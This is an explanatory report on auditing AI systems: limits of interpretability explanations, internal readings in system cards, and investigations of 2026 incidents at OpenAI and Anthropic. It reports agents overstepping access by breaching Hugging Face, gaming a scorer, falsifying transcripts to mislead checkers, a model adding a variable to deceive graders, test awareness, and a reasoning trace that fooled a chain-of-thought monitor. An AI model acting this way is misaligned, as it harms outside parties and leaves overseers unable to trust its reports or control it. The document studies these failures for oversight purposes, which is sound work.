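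The number of explanations generally grew with the size of the network. Networks trained to do several tasks at once had fewer, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers still contained 3,209 parts that could each do the work of those layers.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Such an explanation is often good enough for an auditor. If two explanations of the refund agent predict different answers to some request, the auditor can submit that request and reject one of them. XOR has only four possible inputs, so no new input can separate its explanations, but a language model always has untried inputs. The reply is weaker when an auditor wants to know how the agent reached a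 past decision, since two explanations may agree on every output and still disagree about how the agent produced it.

Another possibility is to tighten the standard, for example by requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. The networks were tiny, so the problem could be milder in a large model, but Méloux and colleagues respond that someone would have to show why it should disappear.

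### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers look for a mapping between its activations and the algorithm's variables. They then swap a variable's value between two inputs, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any network passes this test for any algorithm, given five assumptions:

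- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

The two refund rules show how this can go wrong. Suppose the network refuses new accounts (rule B) and ignores the risk score, and an auditor tests whether it refuses high scores (rule A). Every request produces different activations, so a complicated mapping can identify the request from them and look up its score. When the auditor swaps in a score of 0.2, the mapping produces activations that the rest of the network turns into "pay". The network passes the test for rule A even though the mapping, not the network, applied that rule.

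Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Language models with random weights couldn't do this task, but with a complicated mapping they perfectly matched a proposed algorithm for it.

The usual remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, which can rotate the activations but can't act as a lookup table. With linear mappings, the match became close to perfect only in the trained model. But this restriction assumes that models store information linearly, and researchers have found some concepts that models store in other ways. Auditors may miss these concepts if they allow only linear mappings, but if they allow any mapping, they can "find" whatever they expect.

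Testing the mapping on new inputs helps but is not enough. It helps because the theorem shows only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on other inputs. However, Sutter and colleagues measured their matches on examples held out of training, and the random models still passed. An auditor should therefore also run the analysis on an untrained network. If the proposed algorithm turns up there too, the match is no evidence about the trained one.

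Cryptographic results also limit what anyone can rule out by inspecting a model's weights.

### Internal readings in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic has used these tools to assess models it was about to release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with activation oracles, sparse features and attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe what natural language autoencoders added to the same assessment.

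An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The model's activations, translated into text, referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model wrote anything in it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

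In another case, the model had to use a tool to compute a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A log would show the mismatch but not the reason. The translations suggested that the model had already computed 491 while processing the question, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

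The readings of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, were more worrying. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable stating that it hadn't. Its written output included no reason for this, but the translated activations described the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

Anthropic also looked for signs that models recognised tests without saying so. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the readings indicated such awareness in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it. Anthropic put the figure at 26% for a set of standard programming problems and less than 1% for real conversations. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so these readings make good test results less reassuring.

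The percentages are rough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed awareness of being tested, and in one test they found less awareness in the activations than the model had openly expressed. The readings did move in the expected direction when the researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. They are therefore more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model believes it is being tested.

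Karvonen and colleagues later checked whether the autoencoder had been necessary for four of the published diagnoses, including the language switching and the rigged tool. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The autoencoder may still have led the researchers to the right idea sooner, but these cases don't show that it found anything they would otherwise have missed. Karvonen and colleagues also note that Anthropic's system cards mostly present internal readings with warnings about how far to trust them.

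Anthropic's overall risk rating changed for a different reason. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "very low". In the system card for their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

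## What investigators could reconstruct from the logs of a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym and meant them to work separately, without internet access. Most of the agents that caused the incident ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of them had impossible tasks. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents left each other messages in a shared internal service, mostly about ways to cheat, and some reached the internet. On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which gave them credentials and private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents on 20 July.

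### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. The researchers had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

| Visit | Records available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 285; all the agents' messages, but only late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
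| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and messages | A first account of the agents' reasoning, and evidence that most of their activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A nearly complete history, and the discovery that agents had falsified some transcripts |

Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought. The agents had also posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers interviewed nine OpenAI employees but could not search the company's systems themselves.

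OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI set the period they covered, 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. It allowed thirty direct quotations from chains of thought, although the researchers' private report had more than 100, and it removed details of how it had trained the research model. METR states that, apart from the cases it marks, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

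Because OpenAI had selected the transcripts, the researchers tested whether the set was complete. If it was, each message should match an action in some agent's transcript. On the second visit, the researchers could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. With this set, the researchers traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent.

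A sample of 100 can support a figure of about 95% or more. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Zhao recommends this kind of check against an outside record, but it could not reveal agents that communicated only by other routes. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the system that stored them, so METR can't rule out that agents altered them, though it thinks this unlikely.

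### Using an AI model to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, a person reading 330 tokens a minute without a break would need about 15 years to read all 1,300. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It searched the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts, and selected passages for the researchers to read.

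This was an awkward choice of assistant, because about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR did not notice the model lying about the transcripts but is not confident that it would have detected a lie. The model did make ordinary errors when it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

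A model from another company might not have shared these biases, but using one would have meant sending OpenAI's raw transcripts to a competitor.

The model also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers did not have time to read much of what it had found about the agents' joint projects and team structures. METR still considers the model's help essential, since nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available. But it is less confident in these findings than in those from simpler incidents that people can investigate themselves.

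### What the agents did, how they coordinated and why

The findings rest on different records, and some are much firmer than others.

| Question | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | Tool calls, messages, and timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face | Strong for the main events |
| How did they coordinate? | Messages matched to the agents that wrote and read them | Strong once the transcripts were nearly complete |
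| Why did they do it? | Chains of thought, mostly sorted by an AI model | Good on what the agents knew, weaker on their motives |

The evidence about actions is strong because several records agree, but the transcripts didn't include times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including some of the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs, but couldn't confirm this from the transcripts because they covered only the agents, not the software running them.

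To understand the coordination, the researchers had to work out who had written each message. The agents signed their messages with invented names, which anyone on the board could have copied. At first the researchers weren't sure each name belonged to a single agent, and they mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project. With the larger set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author. They found that one agent had sent about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods, and that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

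The messages also showed agents restraining each other. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent appears to have dropped it. An auditor with only the log of sent emails would not have seen this exchange.

The chains of thought leave little doubt that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the full set, the search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

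The agents' motives are harder to establish. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to ExploitGym's automated scorer or information about it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents, with some agents counted more than once. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The companies agree on the main events but interpret the agents' reasoning differently. METR did not have time to check the sorting carefully, and it acknowledges that the two motives were often hard to separate.

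An agent's stated reason also doesn't explain why training produced a model that would act on it. METR's inquiry did not cover training, but OpenAI reviewed the research model's earlier runs. It found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had become more common during one of those runs and that some had earned rewards. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Making that comparison required the records of many earlier runs.

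### Falsified transcripts

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, so the recorded command or result was not the real one. The researchers learned this only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed it. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, METR would probably have published its findings without knowing that any transcripts were false.

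The agents falsified their transcripts because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read the transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the falsification could not have raised their scores. When operators tell agents that someone will check their logs, an agent that wants to pass the check may try to change the log instead of its behaviour. Tamper-evident logging would not have helped, since the entries were already false when the software wrote them.

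The discovery lowered METR's confidence but did not overturn its main findings. All the falsified entries the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts, and some agents commented on their success in their chains of thought, which they did not try to falsify. But the search missed some cases, so METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher. It also cannot rule out more skilful falsification that left no trace.

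METR's main argument against large-scale falsification is that agents would have had to work up to it from small tests, and the researchers would expect to see some cases in between. This is reasonable, but it depends on searches that had already missed simpler cases. The messages and the records at Hugging Face protect the main findings better, because an agent could not change either source just by altering its own transcript.

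OpenAI's report appears to contradict METR on this point. It says that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may have meant different logs, or the training runs discussed in the same part of its report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before both documents came out on 26 August, and neither resolves the conflict. Anyone relying on OpenAI's monitors needs to know which logs the monitors read and whether agents could falsify those logs.

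### Keeping records and reading them

OpenAI could reconstruct the attack in detail because it had logged the agents' actions and reasoning. It did not stop the attack, although employees had noticed parts of the problem several times.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
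| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Staff began stopping the tests that day and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next |

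The most useful record was the agents' reasoning, but no monitor was running on it during the attack. OpenAI already had programs that monitor chains of thought, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That is a good reason for not blocking an agent's actions during a test, but a weaker one for not monitoring them, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not change what the agent can do.

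OpenAI claims that the safeguards it currently uses in production would have flagged the activity. These include filters for dangerous cybersecurity work, but the filters are weak support for the claim because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so they would also flag agents that were doing the test honestly. A model that reviews risky tool calls is a more relevant safeguard. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

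The other claim is that the chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident it already understood. For its review of past runs, it had used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this behaviour. If the deployed monitors include those improvements, the result is weak evidence of how they would perform on a new kind of incident. OpenAI also does not report how many false alarms the monitors would raise, and staff who receive too many alerts may start to ignore them.

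Even an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, staff read the alert, traced it to the right agents and let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules as well as its monitors. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

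### The case for wider access

People outside OpenAI had asked for more information before the inquiry began. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The two reports in August answered many of these questions, but other researchers can't check the answers because the transcripts remain private.

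METR's own account of the inquiry's limits is the strongest evidence that it was too narrow. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, although its agents had been using message boards in training since May and continued to attack its own systems after 13 July. The researchers saw only one transcript from the period before OpenAI rebuilt the shared service on 6 July. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

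The inquiry also did not cover the people involved. METR could establish what the agents did on 11 July, but not who had decided to let the test continue on 27 June or what those staff knew. On both points, the public has only OpenAI's account. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the inquiry was an audit of the agents but could not provide accountability for the company that ran them.

METR also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in the future, and that this influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The concern is reasonable as long as such inquiries are voluntary, but it gives the company under investigation some influence over how critical the report is.

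OpenAI gave the researchers unredacted transcripts and expanded the records when the researchers showed that they were incomplete. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent and recommends bringing in independent researchers early.

METR had already set out what it thinks such an investigation should cover in a post on 28 July. The inquiry at OpenAI left out three of those topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. To study these, investigators need records from before and after the incident and a working copy of the model. METR had no access to the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevents investigators from testing explanations unless the developer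 arranges supervised access.

METR has since obtained broader terms from Anthropic for an investigation of incidents involving Claude models. The agreement gives METR eight weeks, which both sides can extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators.

### How Anthropic investigated its own incidents

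Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) first described these cases. Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to it. Because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour.

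In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a fourth incident, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

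The assessment had to determine whether the models had made an honest mistake, acted recklessly, or knowingly done wrong and tried to hide it. The main evidence against concealment was in the logged actions, which showed no attempt to remove or disguise evidence of what the models had done. But a log in which a model repeatedly writes "this is a simulation" is consistent with both an honest mistake and recklessness, so Anthropic ran the models again to distinguish between the two.

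In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. It could therefore recognise the evidence but had mostly explained it away or ignored it.

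Anthropic also added signs that the system was real to the transcript, at a point shortly before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, the same share as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

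These results are good evidence of recklessness, because Mythos 5's behaviour hardly changed when it acknowledged that it might be causing real harm. It is less clear whether the model was honest. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. Readings of its activations weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading, but has some doubt about whether the model's stated belief was entirely genuine.

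A single log can also make a model look safer than it is. In another case, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the systems were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. An auditor with only the original log would have seen a model that corrected itself, although it may have stopped only by chance.

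Anthropic assessed its own models and used other models to grade many of the results. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check its interpretation of the most serious case.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, and the results give reason for caution about OpenAI's claim. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. New monitors that review chains of thought afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts did find the case again, because it began by looking for public internet addresses, which appear in the transcripts regardless of what the model writes about them.
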